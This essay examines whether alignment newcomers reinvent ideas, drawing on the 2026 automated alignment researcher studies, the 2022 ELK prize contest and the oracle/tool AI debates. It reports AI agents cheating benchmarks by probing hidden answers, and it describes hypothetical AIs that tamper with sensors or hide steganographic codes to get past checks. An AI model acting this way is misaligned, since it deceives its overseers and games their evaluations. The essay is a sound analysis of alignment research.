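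Leike was one of the researchers who reported a trial of it in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it recovered:

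performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running in parallel on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents found their methods using data about which chat answers people prefer. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried a different high-scoring method on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one prediction at a time and checked how the score moved, which revealed the hidden answer.

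*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In each run, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, wrote it up, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. A monitoring system rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used the test data, and the evaluation disqualified any that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

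For each test, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method that failed one test could not score well by doing well on the others. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

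Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of those seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

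The comparison favours the agents in several ways, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. For deception, Anthropic reports 85 per cent for the agents and 20 per cent for the humans, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents beat the best of those proposals by 20 per cent.

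Another experiment in the same study is closer to what newcomers have in mind. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

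Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. They warn that the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

The old objection, that somebody must check the helper's work, now has a more detailed form. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if none of the AI agents is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Agents that learn from human approval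 will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Combining the evidence is one such task. Suppose that ten studies each double the odds that a new system is safe, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9 per cent. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they count as one study, and the probability is only 67 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be more correlated than human research, because the agents share weights and training data.

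The two groups largely agree about where the difficulty lies. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues when they explain why they chose failures that tests can score, and they list ELK among the problems that are hard to supervise. AI-assisted alignment has therefore produced results on problems where researchers can check the work, but the 2022 objection still applies to the rest. Hubinger's description fits this history better than Wentworth's title does. The newcomers had named a research topic, and specialists took years to find out which parts were tractable.

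### Does convergence count for or against an idea?

It would be tempting to conclude that the newcomers were right all along. But the fact that many people think of an idea is evidence of its merit only if they would be less likely to think of it were it bad:

odds that the idea is good, given convergence = prior odds × P(convergence if good) / P(convergence if bad)

Newcomers who have thought about the problem for an afternoon can't yet tell good ideas from bad, so they are about as likely to converge on a bad idea as on a good one, and their agreement isn't evidence either way. Agreement among people who know the objections is stronger evidence, because some of them would have dropped a hopeless idea. The decision by Leike and others to keep working on AI-assisted alignment is therefore better evidence than Wentworth's 75 per cent, although they also worked for companies with an interest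 in a plan that let development continue.

Wentworth's argument about funding holds even if the ideas are good. If hundreds of people already work on a good idea, one more adds less than a person who tries something else. Results from the automated researchers suggest roughly when such crowding does harm. Wen and colleagues compared agents that each had their own research direction with agents free to choose. The second group soon concentrated on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Chen and colleagues, however, found that variety of methods was not associated with better results, and that giving five agents different human ideas to start from did not help.

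One possible reason for the difference is that published methods already worked fairly well on many of the failures in the August study, so the agents lost little by staying close to them. On the weak-to-strong problem, the best tuned method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so there was more to gain by looking elsewhere. If this explanation is right, convergence will do the most harm on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and most people in the field would say that aligning superhuman systems is one of them.

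The agents' convergence also suggests that similar proposals need not result from poor transmission of knowledge. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed used a single technique from the literature, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents had read a shared survey of earlier work and could see one another's results, which made their proposals more alike. Someone who saw only a list of those proposals might have taken the agents for ill-informed newcomers. Access to earlier work and shared results still seemed to help them do better work. In trials on sycophancy, removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the score by about six percentage points, and removing the literature survey lowered it by nearly nine, though each figure comes from a single run.

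### Why experienced researchers do not "stack"

Wentworth describes newcomers who all start in the same place, but in 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described established researchers who pursue different directions. He said they do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that whenever somebody with vision and drive arrives, they set off in a new direction. He named Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy as people whose programmes do little to speed up one another's. He had tried several times, without success, to get capable people to lead research in the same direction.

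Soares thought this was healthy because the space of possible approaches is large, few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them through it, and each new intuition is likely to lead in a different direction. But it also worried him. In his deliberately crude example, every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so adding researchers would not produce a solution any sooner.

One commenter pointed out that the answer is very different if each project has the same small chance of success in any year. If the average wait for one project is 30 years, the first of n independent projects succeeds after 30/n years on average. Another noted that Soares's worry returns if every project needs at least m years, because the expected wait is then m + (30 − m)/n. Ten projects reduce the wait to 3 years if there is no minimum, but only to 21 if the minimum is 20 years. Here n counts separate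 directions, so ten newcomers with the same first idea add much less than ten separate directions would.

Another reply is the most direct testimony for the incentive explanation. The commenter agreed that the nature of the problem was the main reason alignment research had not accumulated, but partly blamed the culture of the alignment forums. They said people there prefer to reinvent concepts and formalise their own methods because it is more fun and earns more "karma", the points that readers award to posts. The commenter knew of no researcher who would rather review literature than develop their own ideas, but in ordinary academic publishing, reviewers force authors to connect their work to what exists. The commenter thought the field's understanding of agents and predictive systems might have advanced several years faster if people on the forums had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's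 work.

Rewards can also push people toward familiar work. In the same discussion, someone who talks to many would-be researchers said that most of them have their own ideas but believe they must fit somebody else's picture of alignment research to get paid. The commenter thought they were right, except for those with exceptional communication skills or connections. Forum readers may reward an established writer for giving an old concept a new name, while funders may reward a first-time applicant for proposing familiar work.

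### Who stays on a hard problem

To describe what happens after the first idea, Wentworth (2024) imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and soon has small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks those results do nothing to solve the central difficulties of alignment, but Bob feels he is making progress and funders can see his output, so he stays. When this happens across a field, it selects for problems that are easy to make progress on.

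A third character, Carol, gets as far as the hard part of ELK. She realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting those sensors. She can't see where to begin and turns back to something easier. Wentworth thought people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc would be more likely to find a place to start, and blamed the shortage of such people on recruitment through student clubs.

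His characters are invented and he gave no data, so the replies deserve as much weight as his argument. One commenter said that only about 20 per cent of recent MATS participants were undergraduates, and that roughly half of those it accepts are working professionals. Another thought he was far too confident that ELK is hopeless and that debate misses the point, since researchers may have stopped at the first obstacle. A third suggested that persistence had done as much damage as the search for easy problems, because people had spent years on research agendas that went nowhere. Others recognised the incentives he described. One said that almost all junior researchers have reasons to keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that short grants had kept them doing so by requiring visible progress.

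If Alice's story is common, it also explains some reinvention. She is the only person in it who has learned why an approach fails, and she takes that knowledge with her into another field. Commenters urged people in her position to publish what they had tried. One compared this to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers had wasted a great deal of effort repeating studies that others had run but not reported because nothing came of them. Incentives keep this knowledge from being passed on, and a better search tool would not help because Alice never wrote it down.

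Testimony from 2025 and 2026 is thinner and comes from people in different positions. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025, says that its alignment team often meets AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but struggle to work out what technical work they could do. They are stuck at an earlier stage than Wentworth's newcomers, who arrive with an answer. The team responded with a list of research directions, which may help them start but could also lead them all to work on the same few problems.

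About three years after Wentworth's post, a senior researcher from another discipline commented that in the early phase of any field, it is insiders whose ideas are too strongly correlated, because they share concepts, tools, tastes and hypotheses. The researcher argued that outsiders lack the experts' knowledge but don't share their false beliefs either. The comment recommended pairing experienced outsiders with experts, and its writer acknowledged a personal interest, having looked for such an opening without finding one.

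Wen and colleagues raised the problem of unpublished failures again in 2026. Scientists usually publish the idea that worked and omit the promising ones that failed, whereas automated researchers record every dead end by default. Wen and colleagues expect these logs to save the next researcher from rediscovering the same failures. Human researchers could keep similar records, but writing up a failed idea takes time, and under the incentives Wentworth describes, few funders would pay for it.

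## A contest with 197 entries: eliciting latent knowledge, 2022

Mentors seldom know what a newcomer had read before thinking of an idea, and they can describe only the newcomers they have met. A prize contest in January and February 2022 left better records. The organiser, the small Alignment Research Center (ARC), had already published a report on the problem that listed strategies and the cases in which each would fail. All the entrants had access to that list, and ARC counted the entries. This makes the contest a natural experiment on whether documentation prevents repetition, though a rough one, because there was no comparison group working without the report.

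### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from a worry much like the one Yudkowsky raised about Hibbard's machine. An AI that picks whatever actions lead to good-looking camera footage may tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The AI's predictions take the tampering into account, but the footage doesn't show it. Getting the AI to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

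"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the toy example of a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for any person to run well, so an AI runs it. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would approve of. Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video then looks fine, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without representing the trick somewhere in its internal calculations.

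Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a reporter to the predictor. It is a second output that reads the internal calculations and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those:

- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
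- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can see what happened. When a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training could produce either. If the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

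*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay from July 2022, gives an everyday parallel in which a language model completes a sentence about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck", then answers that this is a superstition when a user asks whether it is true. The first answer was not a mistake, because the model's task was to continue the text the way such texts usually continue.

Many ELK strategies try to steer training towards the direct translator by adding a penalty:

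total to minimise = errors on the training questions + penalty

Both reporters make no errors, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty. Complexity is a natural thing to penalise, but doing so can lead training to select the wrong reporter, the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator seems to need only a way to translate the predictor's concepts into ours. Nothing limits how large or alien those concepts might be, though, so in a bad enough case the translation is more complex than the model of a person.

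A case like this counts as a counterexample even if it is merely possible. Christiano and colleagues use this strict standard because they fear that a method good enough for human-level AI could break soon afterwards, with no time left to find another. A strategy that fails by this standard may still work on real systems, and they expect some of the simplest ones to be useful in practice. In the main text, they tested eight strategies beyond the baseline this way, using the builder and breaker exercise that Wentworth later taught.

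### Rules and results

*Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rules. ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample it had listed, so that the judges would have to think of a new one. It offered $50,000 for a strategy that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Promising ideas that ARC had already considered could win intermediate prizes. Entrants could send a rough outline and ask whether it was on the right track. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea publicly with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to survive.

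These rules make the incentive explanation less likely here. Renaming an old idea can benefit an author when readers don't know the original, but these judges had written the list. They also paid for some ideas they already knew, but offered ten times the minimum prize for something new, so entrants had good reason to be original if they could.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one entry in six won a prize, averaging roughly $7,800. Nobody received $50,000, which suggests that ARC saw no entry that was both new to it and promising enough. However, ARC had discretion over the awards and admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls".

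When ARC announced the contest, it wrote that the space of possible strategies was large and that it had explored only a small fraction of it. Afterwards, ARC reported that most submissions, "at a high level", explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC.

Suppose ARC had explored 5 per cent of the space. If entrants had spread out evenly, about 5 per cent of their proposals would have matched ARC's ideas. If more than half did, that region attracted over ten times its share. Either ARC had covered more of the useful space than it thought, or people who encounter this problem tend to think of similar ideas. The overlap may also be only in outline, since two proposals that match "at a high level" can differ in every detail that decides whether they work.

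### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The most popular winning idea grew out of a simpler one that fails. Two worlds can look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer in both because it bases its answer on the footage, while the direct translator gives different answers. A trainer might therefore reward answers that change with the predictor's internal state.

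A dishonest reporter can also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the footage, then describing that world. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best entries of this kind an honourable mention.

Entrants proposed rewarding useful information so that random answers would not earn the reward. In the most common version, an auxiliary AI sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes along the way. The reporter's reward rises with the accuracy of these guesses. An auxiliary AI with limited computing power should have difficulty using randomly chosen answers, while the direct translator gives it the information in a simple form.

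The obvious way to cheat is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter can vary its wording without changing the meaning of an answer, or encode a message in its answers to questions that people don't know the answers to. Say there are 100 such questions, all independent, and the true answer to each is yes nine times out of ten. Honest answers then carry only about 47 bits, because they are mostly predictable. Answers made up as a code can carry 100 bits, so the reporter is rewarded more for lying. ARC thought channels like these were essentially always available, and an entry vulnerable to them got only an honourable mention.

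The better entries tried to close them. Some stripped out the wording or allowed only a few possible answers. Others required all the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not invent each one separately. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that encodes its message by choosing among consistent stories. The stories could differ in what happens on the far side of the moon, which the footage doesn't constrain. A trainer can easily exclude questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, many details of what happened inside the vault are just as unconstrained. ARC was unsure whether a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computation. It treated the possibility as a new pessimistic assumption about the world and awarded prizes to the entries that had forced it to make that assumption.

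### A penalty for reading too many activations

Another group of entries took up Christiano and colleagues' proposal in the report to penalise reporters that depend on the predictor's late, "downstream" results. The predictor first computes what happens to the diamond, then uses that to predict what the camera will show. A direct translator can use the earlier result, while a human simulator seems to need the predicted footage, so the penalty was meant to favour the direct translator.

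Their counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once he has rigged the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he goes on to steal it. A reporter that saves computation by stopping as soon as it has an answer can answer "safe" at that point.

Entrants varied the penalty in several ways. Some charged the reporter for the number of activations it read. Others added a reconstructor, a model that sees the same activations and tries to recover the footage from them, and penalised the reporter if it succeeded. ARC found that the outcome depended mostly on who or what chooses the activations:

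- If the reporter chooses them case by case, a counterexample like the careful robber applies again, because fewer activations may be enough to settle what people will believe than to settle what is true.
- If the designers fix them in advance, an honest reporter may be unable to answer at all. A predictor could store its knowledge as a list of statements, with no way to foresee where a given fact will be.
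- If chance chooses them, and simulating a person takes far fewer activations than translating does, almost any selection that permits an honest answer will permit a dishonest one too.

ARC conceded that the counterexample to case-by-case reading had the same structure as the one in its report but was not technically the same. It was therefore unsure whether those entries qualified, though most had other ingredients that needed a more complex counterexample. ARC had described the original failure and still found it hard to decide whether a new proposal repeated it, so a newcomer searching the report for the objection to their own variant would have found it harder.

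### How far the winners converged

ARC published names beside six families of prize-winning strategies, which makes it possible to measure the convergence.

| Family | Entries credited | Why it might favour honesty | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter useful to another AI | 16 | True answers are informative in a simple way | The reporter hides a code in details that nobody can check |
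| Penalty for reading many activations | 6 | Honest answers may need fewer or earlier results | What people will believe can be easier to work out than the truth |
| Sequence of reporters for ever stronger predictors | 3 | An honest reporter needs only small updates to stay honest | The predictor starts to predict in a new way, and simulating people is the easier update |
| Compressed predictor state | 2 | Compression removes what a reporter needs to guess human beliefs | The most compact summary may come from simulating a person |
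| Continuous reporter | 1 | Honest answers change little when the world changes little | The predictor may store sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning |
| Causal interventions through the reporter | 1 | Changing one fact should change the others plausibly | The reporter recognises the change and plays along |

Two winning entries drawn at random have about a 34 per cent chance of being the same kind of proposal. The 29 entries form 406 pairs, and 139 of those pairs share a family. The largest family accounts for 120 of them (16 × 15 / 2), and the next three account for 15, 3 and 1. If the entries were spread as evenly as possible over the six families, the chance would be 14 per cent.

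The list is not quite complete. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $10,000 prize for Scott Viteri, but the later list omits him. ARC also names nobody for a seventh prize-winning strategy, in which the predictor uses a model of human reasoning as a subroutine. Adding three entries, for a total of 32, would put the figure between 28 and 38 per cent, depending on how they were classified.

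Some entrants were also not independent. Christiano and colleagues thank Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for discussing the report with them, and both appear in the largest family. Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, also appears in the activations family. Excluding both men lowers the figure only to 32 per cent.

The choice of families matters much more. ARC grouped together auxiliary AIs that guess activations, ones that predict future observations, and ones that tamper with or defend sensors, because they were conceptually similar and faced the same difficulty. ARC does not say how many entries each kind had, but if we treat them as separate families and assume 8, 4 and 4 entries, the chance of a match drops to less than 15 per cent. ARC's grouping is better for counting how many different counterexamples it needed, while the finer grouping is better for counting how many different experiments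 a funder could choose from.

Winners may also be more alike than entrants in general, because the listed counterexamples had ruled out most other approaches. ARC described sixteen main strategies, prize-winning or not, and estimated that they covered about 90 per cent of submissions. This gives only a lower bound on how often two random entries would share a strategy. The rate would be about 5 per cent if those submissions were spread evenly over the sixteen, and higher if the spread were uneven.

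### Ideas in the report and ideas outside it

Documentation should have prevented some of the repetition. ARC reports that many entries used AI to help people produce better training data, or used debates between AIs to expose misleading answers. Wentworth guesses that most newcomers from machine learning start with something similar. Christiano and colleagues had covered such methods in the report and argued that they would not be enough even in the best case. Other entries added sensors or made them harder to tamper with, although ARC had explained near the beginning of the report why it did not want to rely on that.

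Some of these people may not have read that far. In the public comments, one questioner admitted to knowing little about machine learning and not having read the whole report. A self-described newcomer spent an hour writing up a plan to put a chip in the diamond that would send signed, time-stamped messages. In *Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, Karnofsky encouraged readers to enter but warned them that the report was "extremely dense", that nobody had tested it for clarity, and that most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. A defender of the transmission explanation can therefore blame the quality of the write-up.

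Others may have read the objection and found it incomplete. ARC acknowledged that a simulator of people with AI assistance might be too slow or complex for training to favour, or might answer every question correctly. It wanted entrants to argue for either possibility, but their entries did not satisfy it.

The popularity of the auxiliary-AI family needs a different explanation, because this strategy is not in the report's main text. ARC may have thought of it earlier without including it there. If so, better transmission would have helped, since publishing the idea with its counterexamples could have led the entrants behind sixteen good entries to work on something else. But those entries also matched one another, and entrants could not have learned from any document what strangers were writing in the same few weeks. That duplication is multiple discovery, and it fits the obviousness explanation,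 since the entrants had the same problem and the same list of ruled-out approaches when they arrived at the same idea.

ARC may have pointed entrants towards using an auxiliary AI to check how informative the answers are, with rules to keep those answers consistent. In the guidance that came with the rules, ARC wrote that better data alone would probably not solve the problem, and that it was most interested in strategies that "open up the black box". It thought a strategy based on behaviour might still surprise it by making the training objective computationally hard to cheat, probably with the AI's help and perhaps through consistency checks, which is close to what the entrants proposed. Good documentation can make proposals more alike, as the shared survey seems to have done for Anthropic's automated researchers.

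The six proposals in the activations family were variations on a penalty that Christiano and colleagues had already published and shown to fail. Anyone who read about that penalty and tried to repair it was building on earlier work, not reinventing it in the sense used here. Resemblance alone is therefore not enough to count these proposals as repeats.

Separating these effects would take an experiment that ARC did not run. Half the entrants would receive only the problem, and the other half would also receive the strategies and counterexamples. Judges would not know which group an entry came from. If documentation prevents repetition, the second group should propose the listed strategies less often. If it also steers people toward particular ideas, that group's remaining proposals should resemble one another more than the first group's do.

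### What entrants knew and how long they took

The comments also show how an informed person can repeat an idea that the report already covers. One commenter, who had read the report closely enough to cite the page on mismatched concepts, posted two rough proposals that ARC had judged to fail against existing counterexamples and asked for an explanation. The first proposal was to reward the AI for using concepts that people can understand, so that the mismatch never arises. A reply cited a published counterexample in which the best predictor may use concepts no person can follow, and developers who insist on familiar concepts will lose to those who don't.

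That reply left someone puzzled, because every penalty seems to make the AI less competitive. The answer was that training the reporter might take about a tenth as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute would therefore add little to the total, while restricting how the predictor thinks could make the entire system worse. The report requires solutions to be competitive, but what this meant for the proposal became clear only in the exchange. The person who gave the first reply was not sure why the commenter's other proposal failed. The reader had already seen the objection but still needed help applying it, as the learning explanation predicts.

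When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest, it also awarded four retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 for proposals people had already made. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates several early ideas and gives cases where they fail. One idea was to train a model to predict what extra sensors would have shown if they had been installed, and to let people inspect the predicted readings. But the model learns only from sensors that exist. When someone describes one that doesn't, the model may treat the description as a sign that something odd is going on, or predict that the AI would have tampered with that sensor too.

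A winner of one of the retroactive prizes, who had been on the LessWrong forum for about a month, defended this approach at length. The winner argued that a separate AI could give instructions for building each sensor, and that some sufficiently small sensor would catch any tampering. A commenter with a lot of background in alignment had independently come up with the same basic strategy, along with a counterexample, in an hour, after spending about five hours with the report. Both people had the same first idea, but the experienced researcher was quicker to see what was wrong with it. This is only one pair of people, and we don't know what else the winner had studied. Still, we would expect this pattern if everyone who works on the problem thinks of the same idea and experience mainly helps people to criticise it.

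Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education but had often talked with Christiano, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. ARC would have awarded him $15,000 if he had been eligible. He did not think his proposals made substantive progress on alignment, but he believed he had achieved his goal of understanding the report well enough to argue with its details. A machine-learning engineer thought of two strategies within two hours of reading and skimming. They seemed so easy to come up with that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and hesitated to submit them. Other people may have had the same ideas without submitting them, so the 197 entries may understate how often the ideas occurred.

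An ARC employee suggested benchmarks for spotting promising researchers. Someone with a technical degree and no alignment experience would be a good fit if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours: ten reading, ten clearing up confusions and ten working on the proposal. The employee expected many existing researchers to need less than an hour. If these guesses are about right, newcomers spend about two-thirds of their time learning what the problem is.

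ARC wanted people to spend their time this way. It described the contest as support for people who were trying to understand the problem well enough to contribute, and Karnofsky wrote that the contest's main purpose was to find people to hire. So ARC was partly paying people to practice, and it was acceptable for them to repeat ideas. Nobody has compared entrants' later work with that of similar people who only read the report, so the contest does not show whether the practice was worth $274,000.

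### Other alignment contests

Few other contests allow this kind of analysis. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, received 135 submissions to its AI Worldviews Contest, which sought novel considerations about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it could be. But there is no listed counterexample that every essay on these questions must survive, so even a judge who had read all 135 would find it harder to tell whether one repeated another's mistake.

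One forum user noticed that none of the 16 cash awards in an earlier series, the AI Alignment Prize, seemed to have gone to anyone with a full-time project outside alignment. The user had not applied, expecting a winning entry to take about a month. The ELK winners included both newcomers to the problem and established researchers, such as Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, with proposals in the same family. Some of the convergence among winners was therefore convergence among experts, which makes it weaker evidence about newcomers than the word "contest" might suggest.

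### ELK after the contest

Christiano gave ELK about a 50 per cent chance of being solvable in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would change the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) view of the problem. The contest did not produce a solution. ARC later questioned part of the set-up in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* A predictor might forecast footage of smiling people without any usable internal difference between real smiles and tampered sensors. There would then, in some sense, be no knowledge of the difference for even a perfectly honest reporter to translate.

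Tom McGrath, who had studied how the chess program AlphaZero represents human concepts, wrote in a forum comment that the work that followed the report "often reinvented existing methods". His examples were sparse probing, which reads a concept from a small number of a network's activations, and causal interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs to see what changes. Two of the prize families resemble these methods, though McGrath did not mention the contest or list specific cases. If he is right, ARC's judges missed some repetition because they compared entries with their own ideas and not with those of a neighbouring field. Entrants could have read the whole report without learning of that earlier work.

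More than four years after the contest, ELK was still on Chen and colleagues' list of problems that are hard to supervise. Newcomers can now read the winning families of proposals and their counterexamples, which entrants in 2022 could not do. If ARC held the contest again under the same rules, the share of entries that still relied on an auxiliary AI would show how much publishing the proposals and counterexamples had helped.

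## One proposal through the record: an AI that only answers questions, 2008 to 2025

The ELK entrants all wrote within a few weeks of one another, so we can learn little from the contest about how objections pass from one generation of writers to the next. The idea of an AI that only answers questions has a much longer record, with versions of it and arguments against it published since at least 2008. In each case, four questions help to tell ignorance from disagreement: whether the author knew the earlier versions, which argument against the idea already existed, whether the author dealt with that argument, and what was new.

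### Oracles in 2008

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* describes it as "a regularly proposed solution" and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, already regarded the idea as a repeat. He wrote that "when someone reinvents the Oracle AI", they usually begin by saying that a machine that only answers questions wouldn't need any goals.

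Yudkowsky replied that a question-answering AI needs goals in order to think. To answer a hard question well, it has to decide what to learn, which methods to try and which answer to give. Very few arrangements of its memory would produce a brilliant answer, so some process has to search for them. People overlook this because answering a question feels effortless, as when someone glances at a watch and says "7:30" without being aware of wanting anything. Yudkowsky expected the goal of answering questions to lead to others, such as gathering information and improving the system's own code. He thought such a powerful search was dangerous if the system didn't share its users' values, even if it searched only for answers.

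He also described a common patch, which is to give the machine an infinite penalty for any effect on the world except through its answers. But a working computer moves electrons and spins disks, and these motions have tiny gravitational effects outside the room. Every option therefore carries the infinite penalty, so the machine has no basis for choosing among them. The designer meant to penalize only effects that matter, but specifying which ones matter is most of the original problem.

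A commenter also objected that advice takes effect slowly because people have to carry it out, so whoever builds an adviser may be overrun by machines from somebody who chose a faster design. Another replied that if researchers can cooperate on safety at all, they can agree to build only oracles. Both sides of the argument about competition were therefore available in 2008, but only in the comments.

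Yudkowsky's post didn't stop the proposals. Between March 2011 and February 2012, readers linked to it from at least six forum threads about oracles, advisers or boxed AIs. Those readers knew where to find the objection, but it is less clear whether the people who started the threads did. One thread was titled "Yet another safe oracle AI proposal", so its author at least knew of earlier ones.

### Karnofsky's tool

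Holden Karnofsky, who entered the ELK contest in 2022, had come to this subject a decade earlier as an outsider. He ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In May 2011 he discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors. According to the edited record by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky suggested designing a computer to report the likely results of different actions rather than act on them. He already knew the idea had a name, describing it as "what some call 'Oracle AI'".

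Tallinn first worried about the calculation, since a machine might turn the planet into computing hardware to get or check an answer. Karnofsky explained that he meant a prediction algorithm running on fixed data and existing hardware. Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered", and had an objection by the next day. Somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program with a goal, which in Tallinn's example was to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The program would repeatedly query the predictor for which data to send over the internet to achieve the goal, and then send it.

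Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to seize power. He compared it to Google Maps, which doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect the car to it, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that. This was a poor forecast, since Anthropic's automated researchers work on the principle Tallinn described, with software carrying out what a language model proposes and feeding the results back to it. The exchange also shows that missing an earlier discussion sometimes does little harm, because Tallinn hadn't encountered this version of the proposal but found a serious objection to it in a day.

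Karnofsky published his argument in May 2012 as the second objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints it. He distinguished two kinds of program that begin with the same calculation:

- An agent works out which action scores highest on some measure, given its data, and then carries out that action.
- A tool makes the same calculation, then shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

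He thought most software already worked in the second way, or easily could. As he read them, earlier writers had imagined an oracle as an agent that was either locked in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky had looked for earlier discussion of the idea. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 answer, called it vague, and noted that two commenters beneath it, Denis Bider and Shane Legg, seemed to have imagined something similar. He had followed a reference to the main academic paper on oracles and found that it also assumed an agent. He complained that there was "practically no public content" addressing tools. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, thought the tool argument was incorrect but conceded in a comment that it was "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". The transmission explanation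 applies here, but the fault lay with the people who had an answer and had not written it down properly.

### Does a good answer require planning?

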